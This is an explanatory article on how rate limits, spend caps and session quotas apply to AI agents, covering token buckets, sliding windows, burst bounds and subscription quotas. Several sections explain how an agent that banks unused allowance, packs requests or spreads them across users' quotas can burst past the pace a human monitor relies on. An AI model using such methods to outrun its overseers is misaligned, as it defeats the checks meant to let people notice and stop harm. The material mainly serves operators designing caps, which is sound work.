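# Rate limits on AI agents, and how saving up actions and spending them in bursts can defeat them

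## What it means to cap an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by acting through other software, for example by searching the web, running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. A cap is an enforced limit on those actions or on the resources they use, such as a maximum number of requests per minute or a maximum spend per month. Companies that sell access to models, businesses that deploy agents, and owners of the sites and databases that agents use all set caps. Most caps are rate limits, which restrict how much an agent may do per unit of time. The allowance refills as time passes, unlike a total budget, which has to last for a whole task or run.

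Operators of networks and websites used rate limits against floods of traffic long before AI agents existed, and agents are mostly subject to the same kinds of limits. But an agent can act far faster than a person for hours, and it can also sit idle for hours. If a cap limits only the average rate, an agent may be able to use the allowance it left unused while idle all at once later. Banking means leaving allowance unused now so that more is available later, and a burst is a period in which the agent acts faster than its long-run rate.

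### The agent loop

An agent runs as a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model sends it a text containing the user's request, some instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to a program outside the model, such as a search or a shell command. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

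Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. On its first pass, Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now succeed. On the fourth, it reports that the job is finished. One instruction therefore led to four requests to the model and five tool calls, only one of which edited a file. It also used tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and that the customer pays for. Anyone who wants to cap this agent's actions has to choose which of these to count.

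The choice of cap matters even in this run. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of passes, and a cap of two would have stopped the run just before the edit, so the developer would have paid for two passes without getting a fix. Developers can also set a budget in dollars for the run. The software receives the cost of each reply only when the reply arrives, so the reply that reaches the budget still completes, and the final bill can somewhat exceed the budget.

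### What to count, and where

The company that runs the model can keep the count. For late 2026, Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5 on the entry-level standard tier. These limits apply to the customer's whole organisation, so all its agents share them. Input that the provider has already stored from an earlier request does not count towards the input limit. By Anthropic's arithmetic, a customer whose input is 80% stored text can process 10 million input tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. Agents in particular benefit greatly from this exemption, because they send the same growing text back to the model on every pass of their loop.

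A business can also run its own counter in a gateway, a program that all traffic between its agents and the model passes through. Microsoft offers one that limits tokens per minute, tokens per longer period (from an hour to a year), or both. One of its sample settings allows each network address 5,000 tokens a minute. The length of a reply isn't known until the model has written it, so several requests sent together can exceed the limit before the gateway counts their tokens.

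The tool that the agent acts on can also set a cap. GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, allows a logged-in user 5,000 requests an hour through its programming interface and 100 at once, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*. It generally limits requests that create content, such as comments, to 80 a minute and 500 an hour. Counting requests like these tracks what the agent does in the world much more closely than counting tokens does.

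A cap can also limit how much money an agent spends. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a monthly limit that a customer can set for an organisation or a single project. When spending reaches the limit, the system either alerts the customer or refuses further requests, depending on the type of limit. Requests also fail when a customer's prepaid credit runs out. Enforcement lags a little here too, so spending can slightly exceed the limit.

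Finally, an operator can limit how many agents run at once. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers Amazon's agent-hosting service, lists a default limit of 5,000 active sessions per account in two American regions and 2,500 elsewhere. A customer can start 25 new sessions a second, and so could reach even the larger limit in under four minutes. H Company, which also sells access to agents, counts a session against the limit even while it is paused or idle. Customers therefore can't save up this kind of allowance by leaving sessions idle.

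### Average, peak and total

Whatever it counts, a cap may limit the long-run average, the short-term peak (the most an agent can do in, say, a minute) or the total. Limiting one of these can leave the others unrestricted. Suppose an agent can post ten comments a second when nothing limits it. Here is the most it could post, using GitHub's two figures for new content and an invented total budget for comparison.

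| Cap in force | In one minute | In one hour | In thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 36,000 | 25,920,000 |
| 500 an hour | 500 | 500 | 360,000 |
| 80 a minute | 80 | 4,800 | 3,456,000 |
| 500 an hour and 80 a minute | 80 | 500 | 360,000 |
| 10,000 in total | 600 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the hourly limit alone, the agent can post all 500 comments in 50 seconds, then stop until the next hour. The per-minute limit prevents that burst, but on its own it lets the agent post 80 comments a minute all month. Even together, these two GitHub limits don't cap the total number of comments. The total budget does, because it never resets, but on its own it lets the agent use up the whole budget in 17 minutes.

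Operators therefore often combine limits, though it is easy to combine them badly. Microsoft's *Advanced request throttling with Azure API Management* recommends rate limits for short, intense bursts and quotas for longer periods, and its sample code allows each network address 10 calls a minute and 1,000,000 a month. But 10 calls a minute comes to only about 438,000 a month, so a caller who uses a single gateway can never reach the monthly quota. A caller could reach it only by using three or more regional gateways, because each region keeps its own per-minute count while all regions share the quota.

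A monthly limit is also hard to classify, because it caps the total within a month but the average over years. Anthropic's standard monthly spend caps, which range from $500 to $200,000 depending on the customer's tier, are an example. A cap of $500 a month doesn't prevent an agent from spending it all on the first morning.

OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic can grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer who has reached a million input tokens a minute should increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. OpenAI may refuse requests after a sudden jump, even when the customer is within every per-minute limit. This restricts bursts more directly than a limit on average use does, although the rule of thumb applies only to heavy traffic.

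### What caps are for

Operators cap agents to protect servers, control cost and limit harm. OpenAI's reasons for its rate limits mostly concern servers. It wants to stop anyone from flooding the system, share access fairly among customers and manage the load on its machines. Google Cloud offers one policy that holds back sudden spikes in tokens that could overwhelm a service, and another that controls spending by setting a quota over a period.

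*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP, recommends rate limits as a way to limit harm. OWASP is a non-profit body that publishes guidance on software security, and "excessive agency" is its term for the risk that an AI system has more freedom to act than is safe. SC Media reported that this risk is third in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications. According to OWASP, rate limits do not prevent the problem, but they reduce the number of bad actions in a given time, which gives whoever is monitoring the agent a better chance of noticing before the damage is serious. This only works if a person or program is monitoring the agent. The harm must also build up over many actions, because a rate limit does not stop a single disastrous action that falls within the allowance.

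A cap that suits one of these purposes may suit another badly. Peaks overload servers, so a cap that protects servers can allow a high average, and a small overshoot hardly matters. A bill depends only on the total. Harm may depend on the peak, the total, or something that no counter measures. In *Usage plans and API keys for REST APIs in API Gateway*, AWS says that its request limits work on a "best-effort basis", that callers can sometimes exceed them, and that customers should not rely on them to control costs or block access.

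GitHub's scoring of requests shows how a rate limit can fail to track harm. Most requests that only read something count for one point, most that change or delete something count for five, and a caller can use up to 900 points a minute on any one endpoint (the address for one kind of operation). This weighting makes sense if changes put more strain on the machines, as they presumably do. But an agent with permission to delete can make 180 deletions a minute, and these score the same as 180 spelling corrections. A spending cap has the same problem, because a command that wipes a disk can be a few words long and so cost very little to generate.

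### Delay and refusal

When an agent asks for more than its allowance, the limiter can delay the request, which network engineers call shaping, or refuse it, which they call policing. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, a guide to the company's system for running agents automatically, describes both. When one job hands work to several agents, the system waits ten seconds between assignments, so handing work to five agents takes about 40 seconds. Users cannot switch this wait off. A project's owner can also set a policing limit of, for instance, five runs per user per hour, and the system then cancels any further run. By default, this limit does not apply to people who have permission to change the project. Unlike most caps, the fixed wait gives an agent no benefit from having been idle, because its next two assignments will still be ten seconds apart.

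Model providers mostly refuse requests over the limit. They return error 429, "Too Many Requests", often with the number of seconds to wait. A refusal tends to become a delay, because the client software tries again. OpenAI's own code libraries do this automatically, and AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes how a client can resubmit failed requests at a slower pace. OpenAI counts failed attempts against the per-minute limit, so retrying immediately doesn't help. A refusal lasts longer when the allowance is slow to return. A customer who reaches Anthropic's monthly spend cap must wait for the first of the next month or obtain a higher limit, and until then every retry fails.

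### Gaming a cap

Gaming a cap means staying within its limit while defeating its purpose, whether or not anyone intends to. Suppose an agent waits twenty minutes for a slow test to finish, then makes many calls in quick succession to deal with the results. Many limiters, including the token buckets that Anthropic uses, let unused allowance build up to a maximum, so the agent can use what built up during the wait. If the cap was meant to keep the agent slow enough for a person to follow, the agent has defeated that purpose without planning to.

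Some companies' official advice includes ways around a cap on requests. OpenAI suggests that customers who hit the request limit but have tokens to spare put several tasks in each request. Glean, which sells search and agent software to businesses, suggests in *Rate Limits* that busy applications spread their requests over several users' quotas. An application using ten users' quotas has ten times the allowance, up to the limit for the whole installation. Whether this counts as gaming the cap depends on the cap's purpose. Fuller requests do OpenAI little harm, because its separate token limit still restrains the load. But if a business caps requests to limit what its agent does to the outside world, fuller requests let the agent do a good deal more under the same cap.

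A cap can delay an agent's actions, and it can prevent some of them if someone stops the agent before it finishes. If the comment-posting agent has 400 comments to post, it needs 40 seconds, with or without a limit of 500 an hour. Adding a limit of 80 a minute stretches the job to between four and five minutes. With 5,000 comments, the two limits stretch the job from about eight minutes to more than nine hours. If the comments are worth just as much the next morning, the agent has lost only time. But if a moderator notices after an hour and shuts the agent down, it has posted only 500 comments, and the cap has prevented the other 4,500.

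## How a limiter counts, and how large a burst it lets through

A limit of 300 actions every five minutes doesn't by itself determine how many actions an agent can take in thirty seconds. The maximum is 30, 300, 330 or 600, depending on how the limiter counts. Network engineers developed the more elaborate counting methods in the 1980s and 1990s for data packets, and the same methods work for an agent's actions.

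The example used below is a cap that lets an agent take one action a second on average (the refill rate, r) and save up at most 300 unused actions (the bucket depth, b). Without a limiter, the agent could take 20 actions a second (its peak rate, p). Methods that count actions in windows can instead use a limit of 300 actions every five minutes, which gives the same average.

### Fixed and sliding windows

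A fixed window needs only one counter. The limiter sets it to zero at regular clock times, here every five minutes. If the count is below 300 when the agent asks to act, the limiter adds one and lets the action through. Once the count reaches 300, the limiter refuses every action until the next reset.

The reset lets an agent take twice the limit in a short burst. Suppose the agent does nothing from 12:00:00 to 12:04:45, then takes 300 actions in 15 seconds, using up the window's allowance. At 12:05:00 the counter returns to zero, and the agent takes 300 more by 12:05:15. It has taken 600 actions in 30 seconds without exceeding the limit in either window. Any agent that can use up its allowance quickly can do this, and it may do so unintentionally if a job happens to start shortly before a reset.

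How much this matters depends on the length of the window. With a limit of one action per one-second window, the worst case is two actions back to back. Parekh and Gallager (1991), in *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks*, discuss Stop-and-Go queueing, a network design that gives each sender a quota for each fixed-length period, or frame. They describe it as allocating capacity by peak rate instead of average rate, and as more restrictive than the bucket methods below. The same kind of rule with a five-minute window barely restricts the peak rate.

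A sliding window removes the loophole by counting back from the present. The limiter keeps the time of each action it has let through. When the agent asks to act, the limiter deletes the times more than five minutes old, counts the rest, and lets the action through if there are fewer than 300. No stretch of five minutes, wherever it starts, can then contain more than 300 actions. The agent can still take all 300 in 15 seconds, but then it has to wait 285 seconds for the oldest ones to drop out of the count.

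The limiter has to store the times of up to 300 actions for each agent. A version that uses less memory stores only two counts, one for the current five-minute clock window and one for the window before, and assumes that the agent spread the earlier actions evenly. Two minutes into the current window, for example, it adds three fifths of the previous count to the current one. The assumption is wrong for an agent that acts in bursts. If the agent took 300 actions in the last 15 seconds of the previous window, this version blocks an immediate second burst but then allows one action a second. By 285 seconds into the new window, the agent can have taken 585 actions in five minutes under a limit of 300.

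### The token bucket

A token bucket stores permits, each allowing one action. (Network engineers usually call them tokens, but they have nothing to do with a language model's tokens.) The bucket starts full, with 300 permits in the example. The limiter adds permits at the refill rate and throws away any that don't fit. Each action uses up one permit. If the bucket holds less than one permit, the limiter can delay the action, refuse it, or mark it and let it through, so that equipment further along can give it a lower priority or drop it.

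*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, gives an example of a bucket that holds four permits and gains one every three milliseconds. When packets arrive a millisecond apart, the bucket holds 4, 3⅓, 2⅔, 2, 1⅓ and ⅔ permits as each one arrives. The first five packets pass, but the sixth doesn't because less than one permit is left. The sixth removes nothing from the bucket, so a packet arriving a millisecond later would pass, using the one permit then available. If the sender instead sends four packets together every 12 milliseconds, they all pass because the bucket refills in exactly that time.

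The limiter can store the bucket's level and the time of the last action, then work out the new level when the next action arrives, as *Traffic Shaping with the Token Bucket Algorithm* explains. This way it doesn't have to add permits one by one, and it needs only two numbers per agent, however many permits the bucket can hold.

Buckets let senders save up permits by design. In the textbook chapter's example, a sender is allowed one packet per millisecond, and the packet due at 6 milliseconds arrives at 6.5. A limiter that enforced a strict gap would hold the next packet, which arrives on time at 7, until 7.5. A bucket can let it through at 7 because the average is still one per millisecond. Agents also act unevenly, since they wait for models and tools between actions, so a limiter that stored no permits would slow down a lot of harmless work.

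The depth also limits how much an agent can gain from waiting. In the example, an empty bucket fills in 300 seconds, so an agent that waits overnight saves no more permits than one that waits five minutes. If the agent stays idle for the rest of the hour after the bucket fills, the limiter discards the next 3,300 permits.

### Two limiters called the leaky bucket

The name "leaky bucket" covers two limiters that treat bursts differently. Turner (1986), in *New directions in communications (or which way to the information age?)*, described a counter that goes up whenever a user sends a packet and comes down at a steady rate. The network discards any packet that pushes the counter over a threshold. This version is a meter, which counts packets but doesn't hold them.

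The leaky-bucket meter accepts and refuses the same actions as a token bucket with the same depth b and rate r, provided the leaky bucket starts empty and the token bucket starts full. Over time, the water drains at rate r until none is left, while the permits refill at rate r until there are b of them. Each accepted action adds one unit of water and removes one permit, so the water and the permits always add up to b. The meter allows an action if it has room for one more unit of water, which is exactly when the token bucket holds at least one permit.

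This holds only if refused actions leave the level unchanged. If they also add water and the level has no ceiling, an agent that retries 20 times a second raises its level by 19 units a second. After a minute, the level has risen by 1,140 units, which take 19 minutes to drain.

In the other version, the bucket is a queue of fixed size. Partridge, in *Gigabit Networks*, an Internet Society column from the early 1990s, calls this the original leaky bucket, although Turner had described a counter. The limiter adds incoming packets to the queue and releases them one by one at a constant rate. If the queue is full, further packets overflow. The bucket's depth sets how many packets can wait but doesn't affect how quickly they leave.

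In the running example, a queue that releases one action a second takes five minutes to release 300 actions, whether the agent was busy or idle beforehand, so the agent gains nothing by saving up actions. A token bucket that holds a single permit and delays actions instead of refusing them produces the same output. GitHub's fixed ten-second wait between assignments to agents works in much the same way.

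Partridge objects that the queue is too simple. Much data traffic has a low average rate with occasional large bursts, and a sender who needs those bursts to go through quickly has to reserve the burst rate all the time, so the reserved capacity mostly goes unused. Partridge reports that many researchers preferred the token bucket for this reason. An operator who wants a smooth stream of actions from an agent faces the same trade-off, since 20 file reads that the agent could finish in one second would take 20 seconds.

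Sources also use the name "leaky bucket" for more than one mechanism. Parekh and Gallager's "leaky bucket" is a token bucket with an added limit on the peak rate. A customer whose supplier advertises a leaky bucket has to find out whether it meters actions or queues them before working out how large a burst an agent can make after being idle.

### The generic cell rate algorithm

Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) networks send data in small cells of equal size. The *Traffic Management Specification* (1999) from the ATM Forum, an industry group, defines the generic cell rate algorithm, which decides whether each cell keeps to the sender's agreed rate. The algorithm gives the same results as a token bucket but can do so by storing only one timestamp.

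The due time is when the next action would come if the agent acted at even intervals. The operator chooses the interval, T, and a tolerance, τ (tau), which is how early an action may come. If an action arrives more than τ before the due time, the limiter refuses it and leaves the due time unchanged. Otherwise it lets the action through and sets the next due time to T after the old due time or T after the current time, whichever is later. Using the later time stops an agent that has been idle for hours from saving up an unlimited number of actions.

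The equivalent bucket has a depth of 1 + τ/T. (The textbook chapter prints (τ + 1)/T, which is right only when T is 1.) In the running example, T is 1 second and τ is 299 seconds, so the depth is 300.

At full speed the agent acts every 0.05 seconds, and each action makes the due time one second later, so the due time gets further ahead of the clock. The 315th action comes at 15.70 seconds but is due at 314 seconds. It is 298.3 seconds early, which is within the tolerance. The 316th would come at 15.75 seconds and is due at 315 seconds. It would be 299.25 seconds early, which exceeds the tolerance, so the limiter refuses it.

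The specification also describes the algorithm as a leaky bucket used as a meter, and shows that both forms accept the same cells. Networks can use another method, as long as it maintains the quality promised to senders who comply.

Delays after the check can make bursts larger. The ATM Forum calculates that if the delay between two points varies by up to d seconds, the second point needs a tolerance d seconds larger to accept traffic that met the limit at the first. So if a gateway holds an agent to a depth of 300 and the delay between the gateway and a tool can vary by a minute, the tool has to be ready for the bursts that a depth of 360 would allow.

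### The largest burst

The token bucket, the leaky bucket as a meter and the generic cell rate algorithm all let through at most b + rt actions in any interval of length t. This is because the bucket holds at most b permits at the start of the interval, the limiter adds at most rt more during it, and each action uses one permit.

Cruz (1991), in *A calculus for network delay. I. Network elements in isolation*, built a theory of network delay on limits of this general kind. A stream of data meets what Cruz calls a "burstiness constraint" if the amount in any interval stays below a value that depends on the interval's length. Earlier approaches mostly treated traffic as random, but Cruz's makes no assumption about probability, so the bound holds even if an agent deliberately times its actions.

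Dividing b + rt by t gives the highest average rate over an interval of length t, which is r + b/t. In the example, the agent can average 6 actions a second over one minute, 2 a second over five minutes and about 1.08 a second over an hour. Over a day, the saved-up permits add only 300 actions to 86,400, or about a third of one per cent, so a daily count would barely show the bursts.

Over very short intervals, the agent's own speed is the tighter limit. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997), an internet standard, combines the two limits. Its rule counts bytes and allows for the largest packet. If we ignore that allowance and count actions instead, the most that can pass in time t is the smaller of pt and b + rt.

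At full speed, the agent removes p permits a second while the limiter adds r, so the stock falls by p − r a second. The longest burst therefore lasts b/(p − r) seconds, starting from a full bucket, and the agent takes pb/(p − r) actions in that time. In the example, the burst lasts 300/19, or about 15.8, seconds and includes about 316 actions, 16 of which use permits that arrived during the burst. The trace in the previous section stopped at 315 because a limiter lets through only whole actions, while the formula treats them as a continuous flow. Once the bucket is empty, the agent drops to one action a second.

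The agent has to let the bucket refill before it can repeat the whole burst. By the ATM Forum's formula, it can take 315 actions every 315 seconds, acting for just under 16 seconds and then waiting about 299. It is idle 95% of the time but still averages one action a second, the most the cap allows in the long run.

Network engineers can tolerate such bursts because the rule limits the backlog and delay they can cause. If a server handles at least r actions a second, at most b actions are ever waiting, and none waits longer than b/r seconds. In the example, the limits are 300 actions and five minutes. Parekh and Gallager prove a stronger result for senders who share a link under their scheme for dividing it fairly. Backlogs and delays are worst when all senders use up their buckets together from the start, and no group of senders can increase that maximum by saving up bursts for later.

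That result is about waiting times on a shared link. It doesn't apply to an agent in a game or a market, where 300 actions at the right moment may achieve far more than 300 at the start.

When an operator turns a limit per window into a bucket, a natural choice is to set the depth to one window's allowance, as in the running example. Over five minutes, b + rt is then 600, which is double the nominal limit and the same as the worst case for a fixed window. The fixed window can let all 600 through in 30 seconds, while the token bucket lets through about 316 in a burst and the rest at one a second.

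Anthropic enforces its limits with token buckets that refill continuously instead of resetting at fixed times, so there is no reset to exploit. It also warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, and that short bursts can then cause errors. Neither statement establishes how many requests a bucket can hold. Under the limit of 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, a customer who has been idle could make up to 8,000 requests in the next minute if the bucket holds a full minute's allowance, but only about 4,067 if it holds one second's.

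### Limiting the peak as well as the average

A token bucket deep enough to let an agent save up actions for uneven work also lets it spend them in a large burst. A smaller depth lowers the peak but leaves less room for uneven work. Operators can limit the average rate and the peak rate separately by making every action pass two buckets. The first has a low refill rate and a large depth to limit the average, and the second has a higher refill rate and a small depth to limit the peak.

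*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example of such a pair. The peak bucket gains one permit every millisecond and holds up to 1.5, while the average bucket gains one every five milliseconds and holds up to 6. A sender with many packets waiting can send them at 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 milliseconds. The peak bucket limits how fast those seven packets go out. The average bucket then runs low, so the sender can't send the next packet until 10 milliseconds, and after that can send only one every five milliseconds.

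If the agent in the running example also has a second bucket that refills at 2 actions a second and holds 5, it can take at most 35 actions in any 15 seconds, where the single bucket allowed 300. But at 2 actions a second it drains the large bucket by only one permit a second, so it can keep going for 295 seconds and take 595 actions before that bucket is empty. This slower burst is nearly twice as large as the fast one because the large bucket has more time to refill during it. Over five minutes, the second bucket doesn't reduce the total number of actions the agent can take.

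The table gives, to within one action, the most actions each limiter in the running example can let through in any stretch of time of the given length.

| Limiter | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 300 per five minutes | 600 | 600 | 600 | 3,900 |
| Sliding window, 300 per five minutes | 300 | 300 | 300 | 3,600 |
| Token bucket, r = 1, b = 300 | 330 | 360 | 600 | 3,900 |
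| Same token bucket plus a second, r = 2, b = 5 | 65 | 125 | 600 | 3,900 |
| Leaky bucket as a queue, one a second | 30 | 60 | 300 | 3,600 |

All five allow the same long-run average. They differ by at most 8% over an hour, but by a factor of 20 over 30 seconds.

Partridge suggests building the two-part limit by putting a leaky bucket of the queue type after the token bucket. The leaky bucket's rate is well above the average but below what the connection can carry, so a sender can still send a burst without taking over the whole connection. The ATM Forum instead tests each cell against several copies of its algorithm, and a cell has to pass every test that applies to it. A cell counts towards a test only if it passes that test.

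*A Two Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999) describes a limiter that sorts packets into three colors using two buckets of permits, one for the peak rate and one for the average rate. If the peak bucket has too few permits, the limiter marks the packet red and takes nothing from either bucket. If only the average bucket is short, it marks the packet yellow and takes permits from the peak bucket alone. Otherwise it marks the packet green and takes permits from both. A network might discard the red packets, carry the yellow ones if it has room and give the green ones good service. An operator could treat an agent's actions similarly, for example by refusing the red ones and sending the yellow ones to a reviewer.

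In *A Single Rate Three Color Marker*, Heinanen and Guerin also describe a simpler marker, with one refill rate and two burst sizes, for services where only the length of a burst matters, not its peak rate. This marker may be enough for an operator who worries about how many messages an agent sends in one burst, but not how quickly it sends them.

Several windows of different lengths can limit bursts the way two buckets do. Suppose the agent has a sliding limit of 300 actions in five minutes and another of 30 in 15 seconds. It can take 30 actions in 1.5 seconds, but then has to wait for the rest of the 15 seconds before taking the next 30. Using up all 300 takes about 137 seconds, instead of the 15 it would take without the shorter window. A still shorter window would break up the groups of 30. DeepMind limited AlphaStar, its program for playing StarCraft II, over four windows at once.

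### Billing that ignores short peaks

Some internet providers leave out short peaks when they charge other networks for traffic. The provider measures a customer's average rate over every five minutes. At the end of the month it sorts the measurements from highest to lowest, discards the top 5% and charges for the highest one left, the 95th percentile. A 30-day month has 8,640 measurements, so the provider ignores the highest 432, or 36 hours of traffic. This makes sense when the provider's main expense is building enough capacity for regular use, since most networks have some room to spare for brief peaks.

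Suppose someone charged for an agent's actions this way, and the agent took 20 actions a second for 36 hours and one a second for the rest of the month. It would take about 5.05 million actions, an average of 1.95 a second, with more than half of them in the hours that the rule ignores. The charge would be for one action a second, but another five minutes at full speed would raise it to 20 a second. Unlike a bucket, the rule limits how long the peaks can last in total before they raise the charge, but not how high they can go.

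Averaging over five minutes hides shorter bursts even before the provider discards any measurements. If the agent in the running example takes 316 actions in 16 seconds and then stops, its five-minute average is about 1.05 actions a second. Anyone who monitors an agent only through five-minute averages will miss such a burst.

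## When saving up actions pays

Token buckets let an agent save permits, but saving helps the agent only if a burst achieves more than the same actions spread out. Suppose an agent starts with an empty bucket and receives 10 permits an hour for six hours. Its job is to check a web page for changes, and the tenth check in an hour adds less than the first. If the value of an hour's work is the square root of the number of checks, making 10 checks every hour yields 6 × √10, or about 19, while saving all 60 permits for the last hour yields √60, or about 7.7.

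Now suppose the agent has to buy 60 tickets in a sale that lasts only the sixth hour, and that buying fewer than 60 is useless. An agent that has used its permits as they arrived can buy only ten. An agent that has saved them can buy all 60, using 50 saved permits and the ten that arrive during the sale, provided the bucket is at least 50 deep. With a depth of 40, it could never take more than 50 actions in an hour, however long it waited. In general, a task that needs N actions within time t requires a depth of at least N − rt, where r is the refill rate.

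Between these extremes, moderate saving can be best. The table compares three ways of using the 60 permits under four assumptions about what an hour's actions are worth.

| Value of an hour's work | 10 every hour | 20 every second hour | 60 in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the number of actions | 19.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| 1 per action | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 if there are at least 20 actions | 0 | 3 | 1 |
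| 1 if there are at least 60 actions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bucket depth required | 1 | 10 | 50 |

When success in any hour takes 20 actions, a depth of 10 is enough, and the agent gains nothing by saving more than 10. An operator who knows roughly how many simultaneous actions a harmful task needs can therefore choose a depth that rules the task out. That depth may still leave plenty of room for ordinary work done at an uneven pace.

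Saving can also help when returns diminish, if some hours matter more than others. In the square-root case, if the last hour's work is worth three times as much as any other hour's, the best plan is to take about 4.3 actions in each of the first five hours and 38.6 in the last, for a total value of 29.0. Spreading the actions evenly gives 25.3, and saving them all for the last hour gives 23.2. Under the best plan, the agent saves a little over half of the actions it receives in the first five hours, which requires a depth of about 29. A StarCraft II player who saves actions for a battle is in a similar position.

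### Deciding without knowing what comes next

The agent in these examples knows which hour matters. More often, an agent would have to decide whether to use a permit now without knowing if a better use will come later. In general, it should spend a permit when the action is worth more than the permit's expected value if kept.

Suppose an agent has a single permit that won't be replaced. One opportunity comes up in each of six hours, and its value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees the value before it decides and can't go back to an opportunity it has passed up. In the last hour it should accept anything, which gives 0.5 on average. With two hours left, it should therefore first accept only an opportunity worth more than 0.5, which gives 0.625 on average over the two hours. If V is the expected value with a given number of hours left, the expected value with one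 more hour is (1 + V²)/2.

Working backwards this way gives thresholds of 0.775, 0.742, 0.695, 0.625, 0.5 and 0, from the first hour to the last. An agent that follows them can expect about 0.80, compared with 0.5 for an agent that takes the first opportunity.

An agent with several permits compares the value of acting now with how much worse off it would be later with one permit fewer. If it has six permits and only six opportunities left, using a permit now loses it nothing later, so it should take every opportunity. Acting also loses the agent nothing when its token bucket is full and about to gain a permit, because the bucket would otherwise have no room for the new one.

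Setting these thresholds requires knowing how likely each value is. *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems* (Zhou, Chakrabarty and Lukose, 2008) gives a rule that needs less information. An advertiser with a fixed budget must decide whether to buy each advertising slot as it comes up, knowing only that the value per dollar will lie between a lowest figure L and a highest figure U, and that each purchase is small compared with the budget. When a fraction z of the budget has been spent, the advertiser buys a slot only if its value per dollar is at least (L/e)(eU/L)^z, where e is about 2.718.

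If the best opportunities are worth ten times the worst, this rule accepts everything until about 30% of the budget is spent. When 50% is spent, an opportunity must be worth at least 1.9 times the lowest value, and when 75% is spent, at least 4.4 times. The last of the budget goes only to the best opportunities. The rule guarantees at least 1/(1 + ln(U/L)) of what a buyer with perfect foresight could get, which is also about 30% in this example. The guarantee holds for any sequence of opportunities, even one that an opponent chose to make the rule perform as badly as possible.

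The first approach lowers its standard as time runs out, because an unused permit becomes worthless when the period ends. The second raises its standard as the budget shrinks, regardless of the time left, so it can finish with part of the budget unspent. An agent that knows its allowance expires tonight should follow the first.

### Expiry and the rush to spend

When unused savings expire, careful saving can lead to a burst of spending just before the deadline. Someone with a budget that expires at the end of the year has good reason to hold money back in case of an emergency. If none comes, they still have the money in the last week, when spending it on anything is better than losing it.

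US government agencies face this incentive because much of their funding lapses at the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that from 2004 to 2009, federal purchasing in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounted for nearly 9% of the year's spending, compared with less than 2% if spending had been spread evenly.

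To find out whether agencies spent this money less well, Liebman and Mahoney compared official ratings of 686 large information technology projects. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a worse rating, depending on the method of comparison. Poor choice of projects may not explain the whole difference, since rushed officials also have less time to write and check contracts. The Department of Justice, which could carry unused money forward for information technology, had only a small year-end rise in such spending. This fits the theory, but evidence from a single department is suggestive at best.

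The US market in sulphur dioxide allowances shows what can happen when savings don't expire. Since 1995 the government has issued power companies with allowances, each covering one ton of emissions. A company can save unused allowances for any later year but can't use future allowances early. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the plants with the highest emissions. A stricter second phase, covering most other plants too, was due to begin in 2000, so companies knew allowances would become scarcer.

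Plants saved many of their allowances. By the Environmental Protection Agency's count, they had 8.7 million allowances for 1995 and emitted 5.3 million tons. By the end of 1999, they had saved 11.6 million allowances. In 2000, companies received about 10.0 million new allowances and emitted 11.2 million tons, so they used only about a tenth of their savings.

*The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman and Montero, 2007) compared the program's first eight years with a model of the cheapest way to save and spend allowances. It found that companies had saved a reasonably efficient amount, though many observers thought they had saved too much. Each further ton of emissions costs more to cut than the last, so a company does better to spread its saved allowances over several years than to stop cutting for one year and start again. Companies could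 have produced a huge burst of pollution in 2000, but had little reason to. Local air-quality rules also limited what a plant could emit, however many allowances its owner held.

An agent's operator can't count on a similar outcome, because it depends on diminishing returns from acting many times at once. But an agent competing for tickets in a sale has an incentive to save up its actions and spend them in a burst.

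### Five-hour and weekly quotas

People who subscribe to programming agents now manage an allowance that expires. Subscribers to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex pay a monthly fee for a quota of use. Both companies have combined a five-hour quota with a weekly one, though neither now applies both to every plan.

The five-hour quota mainly limits peak usage. Woolf (2026) explains in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents lately?* that it staggers use so that servers don't overload. The weekly quota stops a subscriber from using a month's allowance in a day and then cancelling.

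Anthropic added weekly limits in August 2025 because the five-hour quota alone did too little to limit average use. A week contains 33.6 five-hour periods. A person who uses two each weekday uses ten, but an agent that runs day and night can use them all. The company's announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), described subscribers who ran Claude Code continuously, and one who used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. A longer copy of the announcement, in the forum thread *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, also mentions account sharing and the resale of access.

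OpenAI lifted its five-hour quota on July 13, 2026 and restored it for the $20-a-month Plus plan on August 25, Notebookcheck reported. According to Mendes, in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, gave two reasons for bringing it back. The five-hour limit evens out the load on OpenAI's computers, which lets the company keep the weekly quota generous, and newer users had been using up a whole week's allowance by accident. The $100 and $200 plans remained without it.

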